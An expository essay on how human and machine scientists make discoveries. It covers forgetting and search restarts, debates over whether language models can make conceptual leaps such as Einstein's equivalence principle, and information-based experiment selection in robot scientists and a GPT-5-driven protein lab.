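| Forgetting a wrong approach | People can't clear their memories at will | A break helps mainly people who have been misled |
| Recovery from fatigue | Brains get tired | Rest helps most, and helps with new problems as well as old ones |
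| Noticing a useful cue | People can't search everything they know | A break helps if it happens to include something relevant |

A fifth possibility is that people keep thinking about the problem during the break. If so, they should do worse at the task that fills the break. Gilhooly and his colleagues tested this and found that people did no worse, and in one experiment did better. This makes the explanation unlikely for short laboratory breaks, but it is weak evidence about longer ones, such as a mathematician's trip of several days.

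There is good evidence that setting a problem aside helps people forget misleading ideas. Steven Smith gave people word problems with misleading hints, and those who had forgotten the hints after a break were more likely to find the answer. Vul and Pashler (2007) reached the conclusion in their title, *Incubation benefits only after people have been misdirected*. In *Preventing fixation*, Gauselmann and Tempel (2024) report that deliberately forgetting misleading items can keep people from getting stuck. Forgetting may not take long. In an experiment by Eliaz Segal, breaks of four and twelve minutes worked equally well, which suggests that no longer attending to the problem can be enough.

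But forgetting can't explain why a break would help people who haven't started on a problem. Gilhooly's group found that a break straight after the instructions helped people think of unusual uses for an object even more than a later break did. They also found that doing a spatial task during the break helped more before a verbal problem, while a verbal task helped more before a spatial one. Both results fit unconscious work on the problem. The support Gilhooly cites from other laboratories is weaker. It includes an analysis of 92 decision studies, and Nieuwenstein and colleagues traced the positive results in that literature to small samples.

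Even if unconscious work exists, it probably can't do everything that conscious work does. Poincaré wrote that it never produces the result of a long calculation. Gilhooly explains that a calculation such as 364 × 279 requires holding exact intermediate results in mind, which seems to need conscious attention. On this view, unconscious work produces combinations of ideas that the thinker then has to check consciously.

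Poincaré considered fatigue too, but thought unconscious work more likely. Sio and Ormerod's finding that an easy task can help more than rest also counts against the fatigue explanation. Tiredness in one kind of thinking might explain why it helps to do something different after a long session, but it can't explain a benefit from setting a problem aside before any work on it has begun.

Researchers have tested cues by having people do word searches full of animals, or of fruit and vegetables, before each session of solving anagrams. A second session helped only with anagrams whose answers came from those categories. For a chance cue to help in ordinary life, the unsolved problem also has to stay somewhere in the person's mind. Psychologists long believed that people remember unfinished tasks better than finished ones, but Ghibellini and Meier (2025) say this has been difficult to replicate.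 The tendency to go back to an interrupted task has been easier to replicate.

These explanations can all be partly true. Forgetting is the most interesting one to apply to machines, because programmers had good reasons to make search programs "forget" long before anyone thought about artificial scientists.

### Restarting a search

Many search programs make some of their choices at random, so two runs on the same problem can take very different amounts of time. Suppose a program solves a problem in one hour with probability 0.1 and otherwise takes 100 hours. If it runs until it finishes, it takes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.1 hours on average. If it restarts from scratch every hour, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, so it takes 10 hours on average.

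In general, if *T* is the time a run would take and the program restarts after time *t*, the average total is

E[min(*T*, *t*)] / P(*T* ≤ *t*).

The top of the fraction is the average time per run, and the bottom is the chance that a run finishes before the restart. In the example, the fraction is 1 / 0.1, or 10.

The saving depends on run times varying widely. If every run took 50 hours, a program that restarted every hour would never finish. The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose a tenth of all problems always take an hour and the rest always take 100 hours. The average without restarts is still 90.1 hours, but restarting every hour never solves the hard problems. Restarting still helps when attempts are only partly independent. If half of all restarts in the original example repeated an approach that had already failed, the average would be 19 hours.

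Usually nobody knows the best time to restart. In 1993 Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman proved that a program can do nearly as well without knowing it. The program gives its runs 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2 units of time and so on, so most runs are short but an occasional one is long. With one-hour units, this schedule takes about 17 hours on average in the example. In 1998 Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and Henry Kautz showed that run times on real planning and scheduling problems can vary enormously, and that restarts can make programs many times faster. Modern programs of this kind also record the dead ends they have found, so they keep that information when they restart.

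### Language models that get stuck

A language model writes out its reasoning a piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text already in its context. A bad idea near the beginning therefore stays in the context and can influence the rest of the attempt. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that errors in the first step make a wrong final answer much more likely. The paper also describes a method that picks out good first steps and continues only from those, which reduced computation by up to 70%.

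Restarting also requires attempts to vary, and models' attempts vary a great deal. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that making some models begin their reasoning with a different word, such as "Let" or "To", could drastically change both the length of the reasoning and its accuracy on the same question.

Two papers from 2026 test fresh starts more directly. *Re²* compares continuing from part of a wrong answer with reasoning from scratch, and finds that in many cases the wrong beginning substantially lowers the chance of success. The researchers then trained models to start over when their reasoning looked unpromising. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* describes a model that wrongly assumed the corners of a polygon lay on a circle and then kept trying to justify the mistake. Its method deletes the reasoning from the mistake onwards and prompts the model to work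 out that step another way. The researchers attribute the resulting improvement to the changed context rather than extra computation, though they base this explanation on reading individual cases.

Deleting a model's bad reasoning is similar to the forgetting that may explain incubation in people. A human break can also bring rest, unconscious work and hints from the outside world, but the model gets none of these. If the deletion still helps, then forgetting can be useful by itself.

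A model also has to decide when to give up on an approach. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) proves that, for a model with two attempts, switching after a failure helps when the failure is evidence that the current approach is worse than the alternatives. Suppose one approach works 40% of the time and the only other works 5% of the time, and the model is equally likely to start with either but cannot tell which is better. After one failure, it has probably chosen the worse approach. Trying the same approach again works about 19% of the time, choosing again at random 22.5%, and switching 26%. But if the model starts with the better approach nine times out of ten, a failed attempt probably still used the better approach, so trying it again works 35% of the time and switching only 10%.

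The research agents that dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after weak tests may have made this second kind of mistake, since a weak test gives little reason to switch. A fresh context also leaves the model's training unchanged, so the model may well start with the same approach again. The experiments on language models mostly involve problems that take minutes and have known answers. Nobody has shown that the same methods work on research projects that last months, where it can be hard to tell that an approach has failed.

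### Which part a machine needs

Any discoverer whose attempts vary widely can gain from abandoning a bad start. This follows from the mathematics of search, so it applies to machines as well as people. Only humans seem to need to wait. A person may have to take a walk or sleep before they can let go of a wrong idea, whereas a program can delete the idea at once and keep everything else. Machines also don't get tired, so they don't need to wait for that reason either. If unconscious work is real, it lets people keep exploring a problem while their attention is elsewhere, and a machine can do this by running another search in parallel.

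Waiting does help a machine when new information is on its way. A physicist who lacks a crucial measurement should work on something else until it arrives, and so should an artificial scientist. But the machine could keep a list of its unsolved problems and check each new result against all of them, so it wouldn't have to rely on coming across the right cue by chance.

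## Conceptual leaps and whether they need a body

A scientist who gives up a wrong approach still needs a better one, which sometimes requires an idea that no existing theory contains. Peirce called the inference that introduces such ideas abduction. He distinguished it from induction and from deduction, the only one of the three that guarantees a true conclusion from true premises. A doctor who knows that measles causes a rash, and that a child has measles, can deduce that the child will get a rash. A doctor who sees a rash on one measles patient after another can conclude by induction that measles causes rashes. A doctor who sees a child with an unexplained rash and supposes that the child has measles is using abduction.

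The doctor in the last case chooses among known diseases, whereas *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) is about explanations that nobody has yet put into words. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that language models can choose among known explanations. He denies that they can leap to a new one, because he thinks this takes something like a body.

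### Einstein's falling observer

Zahavy's example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In 1907 Einstein was writing a review of special relativity, which covered only observers moving at constant velocity, and he wanted to extend it to accelerating ones. He realized that a person falling off a roof feels no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. If the physicist lets go of a hammer and a feather, the floor moves up to meet them, so they seem to fall together, just as they would under gravity in a vacuum. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable inside a small closed box, which is now called the equivalence principle.

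Turning the principle into a theory took another eight years. In 1912 Einstein asked his friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, for help with the geometry of curved spaces. They soon had almost the right equations, but rejected them because they wrongly believed that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Einstein spent two years on a worse theory before publishing the correct equations in November 1915. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly do this part of the work, since it amounts to a search for equations that meet stated conditions. A program could have found the mistake by dropping the conditions one at a time.

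He argues that a language model could not have supplied the equivalence principle itself:

1. Hardly any data called for a new theory. Newton's law was extremely accurate, and the one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an unseen planet called Vulcan.
2. Induction therefore can't explain the discovery. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes discovery as compression, meaning a search for shorter descriptions of the data. But Newton's law left almost no error to remove, and a program that compressed data would sooner have added Vulcan than curved space and time.
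3. Deduction can't explain it either, because deduction starts from axioms and the principle was a new axiom.
4. Einstein found the principle by imagining what a falling body would feel.
5. Language models learn from text and have no sensations to draw on, so they can't do the same.

As a remedy, Zahavy proposes a world model, a program that simulates an environment. It must let the user intervene, as Google DeepMind's Genie does, because a machine repeating Einstein's elevator thought experiment would have to be able to cut the cable. Zahavy limits the proposal to the physical sciences.

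The first step leaves out a conflict between theories. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, but under special relativity no influence can travel faster than light. Zahavy agrees that a model could spot such a contradiction, but says that finding an error is different from fixing it.

The last step follows only if imagined sensation is the only way to reach the principle, and a little algebra suggests otherwise. If the box accelerates upwards at a rate *a*, every object that nothing is pushing accelerates downwards at *a* relative to the floor, whatever it is made of. Under gravity of strength *g*, Newton's laws give

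inertial mass × acceleration = gravitational mass × *g*,

where inertial mass is an object's resistance to being pushed and gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. Experiments had shown that the two masses are equal to about one part in a billion. They therefore cancel, which leaves an acceleration of *g*. The box and the gravitational field give the same motion whenever *a* equals *g*, and a program that compared equations could notice this without imagining anything.

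The algebra covers only falling objects, but Einstein assumed that the match holds for everything in physics, including light. A beam of light crossing the accelerating box would seem to curve, so gravity must bend light too. This extension was the bold part of the idea. Nobody has felt light bend, so it is hard to see how sensation could have supplied it.

World models may not help much with this part either. A simulated elevator would show objects falling together, which physicists had known since Galileo. Zahavy himself says the critical bottleneck is turning a simulation into formal axioms. A better simulator doesn't obviously remove that bottleneck.

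### Feynman's route to the same equations

Another objection is that physicists can reach general relativity without the elevator. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, describe a reply to Zahavy that Yong Zheng-Xin posted on his blog in August 2026. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's field equations largely by deduction. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory, in which particles carry forces. In outline, the argument goes like this:

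- Gravity has unlimited range, so the particle that carries it should have no mass.
- Every kind of particle has a fixed spin, a built-in amount of rotation. A force carried by a spin-1 particle makes like charges repel, as in electricity, but masses attract each other. A spin-0 particle would make them attract, but in the simplest theory it would have no effect on light. Spin 2 is the lowest value that gets both right.
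- A massless spin-2 particle can interact consistently only with a quantity that is conserved, namely the total energy and momentum. The total includes the energy of the gravitational field, so gravity itself produces more gravity.
- Adding this contribution changes the energy of the field, which calls for another correction, and then another. The whole series adds up to Einstein's equations.

On this route, nobody has to assume that all objects fall alike, because that follows from the particle interacting equally strongly with every form of energy.

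Feynman's route was much easier to find in hindsight. Einstein developed his theory before physicists introduced spin in 1925 and the theory of a massless spin-2 particle in 1939. Astronomers first measured the Sun's gravity bending starlight in 1919, when they were testing Einstein's theory, so he couldn't have used that measurement to reject spin 0. Feynman also knew which equations he was aiming for, and some physicists argue that the series leads to them only with extra assumptions.

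Feynman's derivation is weak evidence that a machine could have found general relativity in 1907, but better evidence that the theory's equations can be discovered without imagining falling. A civilization that developed quantum theory first might have reached them through Feynman's argument. It would still have needed the conceptual leaps behind quantum theory, which may or may not have depended on bodily experience.

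### Recognizing the same structure in two fields

Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, accepts that people with bodies created the diagrams and equations of science, but denies that a reasoner needs a body to use them. He has in mind leaps in which a reasoner recognizes that two things studied in different fields are mathematically the same. The reasoner has to say exactly which part of one corresponds to which part of the other, so a single mismatch can refute the idea.

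Farmer's evidence is a session with the language model Claude Fable 5 on 10 July 2026. The model received a figure about gravitational-wave memory, the lasting distortion that a passing gravitational wave leaves behind, and an instruction to search the web for similar-looking images and check their sources for useful ideas. The figure showed short double-headed arrows spread over a sphere. Claude remarked that astronomers draw similar maps for weak lensing, in which matter between us and distant galaxies slightly distorts the galaxies' apparent shapes. It then proposed that the equations relating memory to its source are equivalent to those astronomers use to map matter from the distortions.

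The proposal passed a mathematical check. Both sets of equations multiply each pattern on the sphere by the same factor, apart from a constant:

(*ℓ* − 1) × *ℓ* × (*ℓ* + 1) × (*ℓ* + 2),

where *ℓ* is a whole number that increases as the pattern gets finer. The factor is zero when *ℓ* is 0 or 1, so neither method can recover the coarsest patterns.

A person had supplied the search strategy, though, and the figure contained equations as well as pictures. Farmer also can't rule out that earlier sessions with the same model influenced it, and no independent group has repeated the check. The factor is standard for this type of field on a sphere, so a specialist may find the match less surprising. Farmer has designed a benchmark of thirty cases, including misleading look-alikes, but has not yet reported results.

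Even if the case holds up, it covers only part of what Zahavy means by a leap. Farmer does not expect his method to produce new causes or mechanisms. But Balani and Panda suggest that the equivalence principle may itself be a recognition that two things are the same, since it treats inertial and gravitational mass as one quantity. The algebra of the box supports this for falling objects, but not for the extension to light.

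### Planck and the cost of being wrong

Balani and Panda's own counterexample is Max Planck. By the autumn of 1900 he had a formula that fitted the measured light from hot bodies, but he couldn't explain why it worked. To derive it, he assumed that matter exchanges energy with light only in chunks of size

*E* = *hν*,

where *ν* is the light's frequency and *h* is a constant. In classical physics, each mode of vibration has the same average energy *kT*, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is another constant. With chunks, the average becomes

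*hν* / (e^(*hν*/*kT*) − 1).

If a chunk is a tenth of *kT*, this is about 95% of the classical value, but if a chunk is ten times *kT*, it is about 0.05%. High frequencies therefore carry hardly any energy, as experiments had found.

Planck's derivation is a good counterexample to the claim that new physical axioms require bodily simulation. He took its counting method from Ludwig Boltzmann's work on atoms, and nothing in the derivation depends on imagining a sensation. Zahavy could reply that Planck at first treated the chunks of energy as a mathematical device and that the real leap came in 1905, when Einstein took them literally. Zahavy would then have to show that Einstein used bodily imagination for that leap too.

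Balani and Panda then make a necessity claim of their own. As they tell the story, classical physics predicted that a hot body would give off infinite energy, and Planck could not tolerate so large an error. They conclude that a system can produce a genuinely new axiom only if its errors have a physical cost that grows with their size. In symbols,

∂*E*cost/∂*ε* > 0,

where *ε* is the size of the error and *E*cost is the physical cost of the operation. A language model with fixed settings spends no more energy on a wrong answer than on a right one. They also cite experiments by Ahmed Gamal Eldin, in which a large model's accuracy fell from 100% on familiar problems to 17% on unfamiliar ones, while its uncertainty about which word to write next hardly changed.

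The conclusion doesn't follow. Historians of physics generally reject the story about infinite energy, because that prediction played little part in Planck's thinking in 1900. He was trying to justify a formula that already fitted the data. Balani and Panda also describe Planck's years of failed attempts and the professional harm Boltzmann suffered for defending atoms, but neither is what their argument needs, which is a measure of physical energy tied to error. Boltzmann was right about atoms, so the harm he suffered didn't grow with his error.

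Another problem is that *ε* is defined as the distance from the correct answer, which a discoverer doesn't know. A discoverer can respond only to errors it can detect, such as a conflict with a measurement or another theory, and programs can do this too. An agent that keeps working until its answer passes a test uses more energy the longer it stays wrong. If that satisfies the criterion, some existing systems already meet it; otherwise, Balani and Panda need to explain what else a system must have. They propose two experiments to test the criterion but haven't run either.

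Gamal Eldin's result does point to a practical weakness, since a model that can't detect when a problem is beyond its abilities may also fail to detect that it needs a new idea. Any discoverer needs a way to distinguish contradictions that require a new theory from discrepancies it can safely ignore. But a program could do this with a score, and its errors wouldn't have to consume extra energy.

### Overriding a default answer

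In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) tested one part of the leap. They gave language models incomplete tables to fill in, added conditions that ruled out the most natural answer, and checked whether the models could find the correct one.

In the simplest puzzle, a hidden set lies between one input and one output. The input points to a member of the set, and every member points to the output. An operation that can move members around must leave the input's member in place, and doing it twice must put everything back. Without further conditions, the natural answer is a set with one member. The researchers then required that the operation move something and that the set have at most three members. The only structure that then works has three members, one that stays put and two that swap places. A random guess would be right 3 times in 25, compared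 with about once in 1.6 billion for the hardest puzzles.

The researchers defined the natural answer with Kan extensions, a construction from category theory that completes partial data using nothing else. To check that the natural answer was each model's default, they also gave the model the puzzles without the extra conditions. Control puzzles had conditions that made the natural answer correct.

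Across 14 models and 259 puzzles, the natural answer appeared only once in 13,300 attempts where the conditions excluded it. But a model can avoid the natural answer and still be wrong. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, for example, broke a rule in almost 99% of their attempts. The stronger evidence comes from GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the main set of puzzles, they gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 attempts without the extra conditions and the correct new answer in 159 of 162 attempts with them. They also passed all 54 controls. Some other models ran out of tokens while reasoning. Raising the limit from 12,000 to 18,000 tokens for four of them increased correct answers from 177 to 353 out of 432.

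Capable models can therefore abandon a default when stated conditions exclude it. But the researchers supplied those conditions and specified the kind of answer to give. This is closer to giving Einstein the equivalence principle and asking for the equations, which Zahavy already thought a model might manage. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how a discoverer gets from an anomaly to the conditions or invents a new kind of answer. They have also worked out the mathematics of a case in which later evidence contradicts an answer that fitted everything known before, but they have not yet tested whether models would revise that answer.

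### Testing models on discoveries they could not have read about

A more direct test of Zahavy's claim would be to train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes the leap. The cutoff date matters a great deal. Einstein arrived at the equivalence principle in 1907, so the training text for the model in *A Language Model from 1913* could have included it, and the model would be a fair test only of the later search for the equations of general relativity. Talkie's training text runs up to 1930, so it covers general relativity and much of quantum mechanics. GPT-1900 has a better cutoff for testing relativity, but its developers used hindsight in choosing what to train it on.

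It is also difficult to check that no later knowledge has leaked in. *A Language Model from 1913* tests whether models can recall events after their cutoffs, using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Failing to recall later events is evidence against a leak only if the model can recall earlier ones, because a weak model might fail at both.

There seems to be no published case of a model trained on old text arriving by itself at the equivalence principle or Planck's idea that energy comes in chunks. This isn't strong evidence for Zahavy's view, because the models are small. Talkie, one of the largest, learned from 260 billion tokens, according to *Time Machine Experiments*, while today's leading models learn from trillions. A success would count strongly against his view, since the model would have had only text.

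*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) tests modern models on recent findings in materials science and regulatory genomics, the study of how cells control their genes. The models had to produce exact results that became known only after their training data ended. The proportion of facts that occurred only once in the training data was a key factor in how well they did. Statisticians use a similar count to estimate how much remains unseen. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, she has probably yet to see many others.

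These tests show whether a model can go beyond the facts it has read. However, the researchers chose the form of the answers beforehand, so the models didn't have to come up with a new concept.

### Finding the problem

In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Djajadikerta uses William Farr's records of the 1849 cholera outbreak in London to illustrate the danger of fixing the form of the answer. Farr found that deaths fell with height above the Thames and thought this was because bad air collected in low places, but low-lying districts were also closer to the contaminated river. A program trained on his records might have predicted the next outbreak well, but Djajadikerta argues that it could not have proposed a waterborne microbe as the cause, because nobody had recorded one. The physician John Snow argued in 1849 that cholera spread through water, decades before Robert Koch identified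 the bacterium in the 1880s. This new idea about the cause gave Snow a reason to collect different data, and he later compared deaths among customers of different water companies.

Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, distinguish easy problems from hard ones. In an easy problem, people have already specified the inputs, outputs and a way to score the outputs, although finding a good solution may take enormous effort. The hard problem is working out what to solve. It includes deciding which phenomena a theory should explain and what constraints it should satisfy. Scientists often revise both as they go.

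One of their examples is the discovery of oxygen. According to an eighteenth-century theory, metals contain phlogiston, a substance that escapes when they are heated. STAHLp, a program from the 1980s, started with two premises: mercury consists of phlogiston and calx of mercury (now called mercury oxide), and calx of mercury consists of mercury and a gas. Together they imply that the calx contains itself. The program removed this contradiction with the smallest change it could find, adding the gas, oxygen, to the mercury side of the first premise.

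Before Antoine Lavoisier could pose the problem that STAHLp solved, he had to treat air as a chemical substance and insist that the total weight stay the same in a reaction. Most chemists in continental Europe did not think that air could combine with other substances, and they did not routinely measure the gases in a reaction. STAHLp's designers had also picked two useful beliefs out of many conflicting observations.

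AlphaFold's designers made a similar choice. The original protein-folding problem was to explain how a chain of amino acids moves into its final shape. The designers set out to predict only the final shape, which let them use plenty of data on related proteins that reveals little about the movement. AlphaFold's success therefore depended partly on people choosing a different problem, and the original one is still unsolved.

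Of these cases, James Clerk Maxwell's work on electromagnetism best supports Zahavy. Maxwell pictured magnetism as spinning vortices in a medium, realized that neighbouring vortices would rub against each other, and put small wheels between them, as in a machine. He then used the wheels to model electric current. He was clearly reasoning with an imagined mechanism, but that doesn't show that he needed to feel it move. Farmer argues that a drawing or another representation might have served just as well, and that the historical evidence can't settle the question.

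Battleday and Gershman think that people who want to automate solving the hard problem should study scientists, because humans are the only known system that can solve it. They recommend historical case studies, observation of working laboratories and large online experiments. They also want artificial scientists to learn which problems matter, much as graduate students do from their advisers.

Their assessment of machines dates from 2024, but more recent results don't clearly overturn it. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 proposed reasonable hypotheses, but people had given them the questions. In Gideoni and colleagues' study, people reformulated the uncertainty inequality problem, which helped more than any of the search methods did.

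Studying scientists is a sensible way to find out what reformulating a problem involves. It can't show that a machine has to do it the same way, because all the examples are human. The studies should also include reformulations that led nowhere, or researchers may mistake a habit of all scientists for the cause of success. Lavoisier also needed new equipment to measure the densities of gases, so his achievement wasn't entirely conceptual.

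## Choosing experiments when tests are cheap or scarce

Bad air and dirty water explained William Farr's cholera records equally well, but John Snow's comparison of water companies could distinguish between the two explanations. In some streets, neighbours breathed the same air but got their water from different companies, so only the dirty water explanation predicted that their death rates would differ.

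Information theory offers a way to measure how decisive an experiment is likely to be. Sverchkov and Craven (2017), in *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, describe a rule from 2000 for choosing experiments on genes. Suppose there are *N* equally likely hypotheses and *n*(*x*) of them predict the result *x*. The expected information gain, in bits, is

−Σ (*n*(*x*)/*N*) × log2(*n*(*x*)/*N*).

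An experiment provides no information if every hypothesis predicts the same result. If half predict yes and half predict no, it provides one bit, the most that any yes-or-no experiment can. A scientist on a budget also has to consider the price, since half a bit for $10 is better value than a whole bit for $50.

People who do experiments by hand can't do many, so they have a reason to choose them carefully. A machine that controls a building full of robots may have less reason to.

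### Ten tests or a thousand

Suppose exactly one of 1,024 equally likely hypotheses is true, and each test takes a week and gives a reliable yes or no. Identifying the true hypothesis takes 10 bits of information. If a single test can show whether the true hypothesis is in any chosen group, a scientist can halve the set every week and finish in ten weeks with ten tests. The scientist could instead test every hypothesis separately in a single week, using about a thousand tests, each with an expected gain of only about 0.01 bits. Of these two methods, testing everything at once is cheaper if a week's delay costs more than about 113 times as much as a test.

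A third method is better than both. The scientist numbers the hypotheses from 0 to 1,023 and writes each number with ten binary digits. The first test checks whether the true hypothesis has a 1 as its first digit, the second checks the second digit, and so on. None of these tests depends on another's result, so the scientist can run all ten in the same week.

Running tests in sequence helps only when a useful test depends on earlier results. Suppose each round of tests takes a week, the hypotheses come in 32 families of 32, and the tests that distinguish the members of one family don't work on any other. Five tests identify the family and five more identify the member, so a scientist who waits for the first results needs ten tests and two weeks. A scientist who runs every test in one week needs the five that identify the family plus five for each of the 32 families, or 165 in total. If the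 second set can't be designed without the first results, the work takes two weeks no matter how many tests the scientist can run.

Tests run at the same time also have to complement one another, because the two that look best individually may split the hypotheses in the same way, and then the second adds nothing. Sverchkov and Craven describe a simulation in which choosing a batch of experiments jointly was much more efficient than choosing those with the highest individual scores.

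Choosing well takes work, because the formula requires working out what every hypothesis predicts. Sverchkov and Craven say that nobody had shown that any of the methods they reviewed worked well on networks of thousands of genes. Information gain also isn't always the best guide. In one comparison, a simpler rule did better by picking the experiment on which two of the leading hypotheses disagreed most.

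### How Adam chose its experiments

The robot scientist Adam worked on yeast. Biologists knew that certain enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) had to exist in yeast, but didn't know which genes encoded them. Adam's cycle went as follows:

1. It searched for yeast genes similar to genes for the same enzyme in other organisms. It wrote each match as a statement in logic, such as encodesORFtoEC('YBR166C', '1.1.1.25'), which means that the first item, a gene, encodes the second, an enzyme.
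2. It used a logical model of yeast metabolism to predict how a strain without that gene would grow when given particular nutrients.
3. It chose which strains and nutrients to test.
4. Its robots mixed them, kept them warm and measured the growth.
5. It analysed the results, revised the probabilities of the hypotheses and began again.

*Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven, 2009) describes such an experiment. Yeast converts the compound chorismate into prephenate. A strain without the gene YPR060C could not grow without supplements or with added chorismate, but it grew with added prephenate. The missing gene therefore seems to encode the enzyme for this conversion.

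The project's rule for the third step was to minimize the expected cost of reaching a single hypothesis:

EC(*M*) = min over *e* of [*C*(*e*) + *P*(*e*) × EC(*M*yes) + (1 − *P*(*e*)) × EC(*M*no)].

Here *M* is the set of hypotheses not yet ruled out, *C*(*e*) is the cost of experiment *e*, and *P*(*e*) is the probability of a positive result. *M*yes and *M*no are the hypotheses that would remain after a positive or a negative result. An exact answer would require considering every possible sequence of experiments, so the program estimated how many more tests it would need and multiplied that by their average cost.

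Suppose four equally likely hypotheses remain. Test A costs $10 and separates one of them from the other three, while test B costs $30 and splits them into two pairs. After B, one more test is enough. After A, there is a one-in-four chance that the search is over and a three-in-four chance that three hypotheses remain, which the program counts as two more tests, so the average is 1.5 more tests. If later tests cost $30 each, the expected total is $55 starting with A and $60 starting with B, so the less informative test is better. If later tests cost $100 each, the totals are $160 and $130, so B is better.

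The team first tried this rule on an earlier robot, before Adam's laboratory was ready in late 2005. The robot's task was to rediscover the roles of eight known genes. According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, doing all 360 possible experiments would have taken more than 180 days. Simulations suggested that five well-chosen rounds, or ten days, would be enough for most of the genes.

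*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) reports that the rule cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. Much of the saving over random choice probably came from avoiding one of the nine nutrients, which cost over 900 times as much as the cheapest and appeared in a fifth of the possible experiments. Five random experiments on a gene would include it about two times in three.

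Bryant, Muggleton and colleagues (2001), in *Combining inductive logic programming, active learning and robotics*, found that choosing the cheapest experiment cost less in total than their own method but took ten days to reach 80% accuracy. Random choice took six days, and their method took four. According to Craven, the team also compared their robot with nine graduate computer scientists and biologists and found no significant difference between the robot and the best human in the number of rounds needed.

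Adam itself later tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of them. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, also describe a mistake. Adam concluded that the gene YIL033C encoded a particular enzyme, because a strain without it grew as predicted. But the gene also helps to regulate metabolism, which could explain the same growth, and Adam's model didn't include that kind of regulation. (Some evidence suggests that the gene does both.)

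Expected information gain has the same weakness, because it covers only the hypotheses on the list. If they all share a false assumption, they may all predict the same result for a test of that assumption, and the test's expected information gain is then zero. One remedy is to keep some probability for "none of these". If a scientist thinks there is a 5% chance that the assumption is false, a test certain to show whether it is false has an expected gain of about 0.29 bits. DeBardeleben similarly recommends that laboratories reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of their work.

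### Eve and testing everything

Adam's successor, Eve, searched for compounds that worked as drugs and didn't have to decide between rival explanations. King therefore calls Adam the ancestor of AI scientists and Eve the ancestor of self-driving laboratories, in which the results of one set of experiments determine the next.

*Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) reports that Eve could test more than 10,000 compounds a day. Its main library had about 14,400, so it was practical to test them all, as drug companies usually do. Eve could also test a random part of the library, learn to predict a compound's activity from its structure, and use those predictions to choose the next batch of 64. It preferred compounds with high predicted activity or very uncertain predictions, so that it could use what it had learned and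 keep learning.

Williams and colleagues estimated when this selective method would save money. They simulated it using results for the whole library, counting the money saved on untested compounds and subtracting the value of any missed drugs and the cost of extra rounds. For one malaria target, it was best to stop after testing between a third and a half of the library. The method would save more with larger libraries, more expensive compounds and faster rounds.

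One of Eve's best results came from testing every one of about 1,600 approved drugs, a collection that Williams and colleagues considered too small for selective screening. The robot found that TNP-470, which researchers had investigated as a cancer drug, blocks an enzyme in a malaria parasite. Further tests showed that the parasite's enzyme was about a thousand times as sensitive to the drug as the human version.

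To make such a simple method work, people had to choose the enzyme and engineer yeast strains whose growth would show whether a compound inhibited the parasite's version but not the human one. Developing each test took one person about a month and cost $15,000. After that, running it on another compound was cheap.

### Thirty thousand recipes for a protein

In a project they announced in February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used a language model to choose experiments on a larger scale. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how GPT-5 designed recipes for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins by mixing DNA with the contents of broken-open cells and various chemicals. The aim was to make a green fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible. Because the protein glows, a machine can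 easily measure how much of it a recipe produces.

GPT-5 designed plates of 78 recipes, with four copies of each. Software rejected any plate that the laboratory couldn't make. Robots then mixed the ingredients, usually left them for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

| Round | Plates | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 started without any experimental results |
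| 2 | 32 | It had the results of the first round |
| 3 | 64 | People added ingredients that it had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | It got internet access, analysis software and a paper on the best earlier recipe; people also improved the DNA and the cell extract |
| 5 | 62 | The method stayed much the same |
| 6 | 128 | People introduced a new way of grading its reasoning |

The six rounds covered 29,527 recipes, and the whole project covered about 36,000 in six months. At 20 hours each, testing the 29,527 one after another would have taken 67 years. If all the plates in a round could run together, the six rounds would have needed five days of waiting, so most of the six months evidently went on things other than waiting for tests.

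The cost of a gram of protein fell 40%, from $698 with the best earlier recipe to $422, and the yield rose 27%. However, the figures for the earlier recipe came from another laboratory's paper, not from a side-by-side test. Part of the saving also came from a standard procedure that used less cell extract and DNA, which are by far the most expensive ingredients. By a rough calculation from the published figures, this accounts for about four-fifths of the saving per litre of mixture. GPT-5 still had to find recipes that gave a good yield with the smaller amounts.

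Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and replaced solutions that were giving inconsistent results. Performance jumped in the fourth round, but so much had changed beforehand that nobody can tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5's new tools and how much from better materials. GPT-5 does deserve some credit, because it had suggested several of the ingredients that made the earlier recipe cheap before it saw the paper on that recipe.

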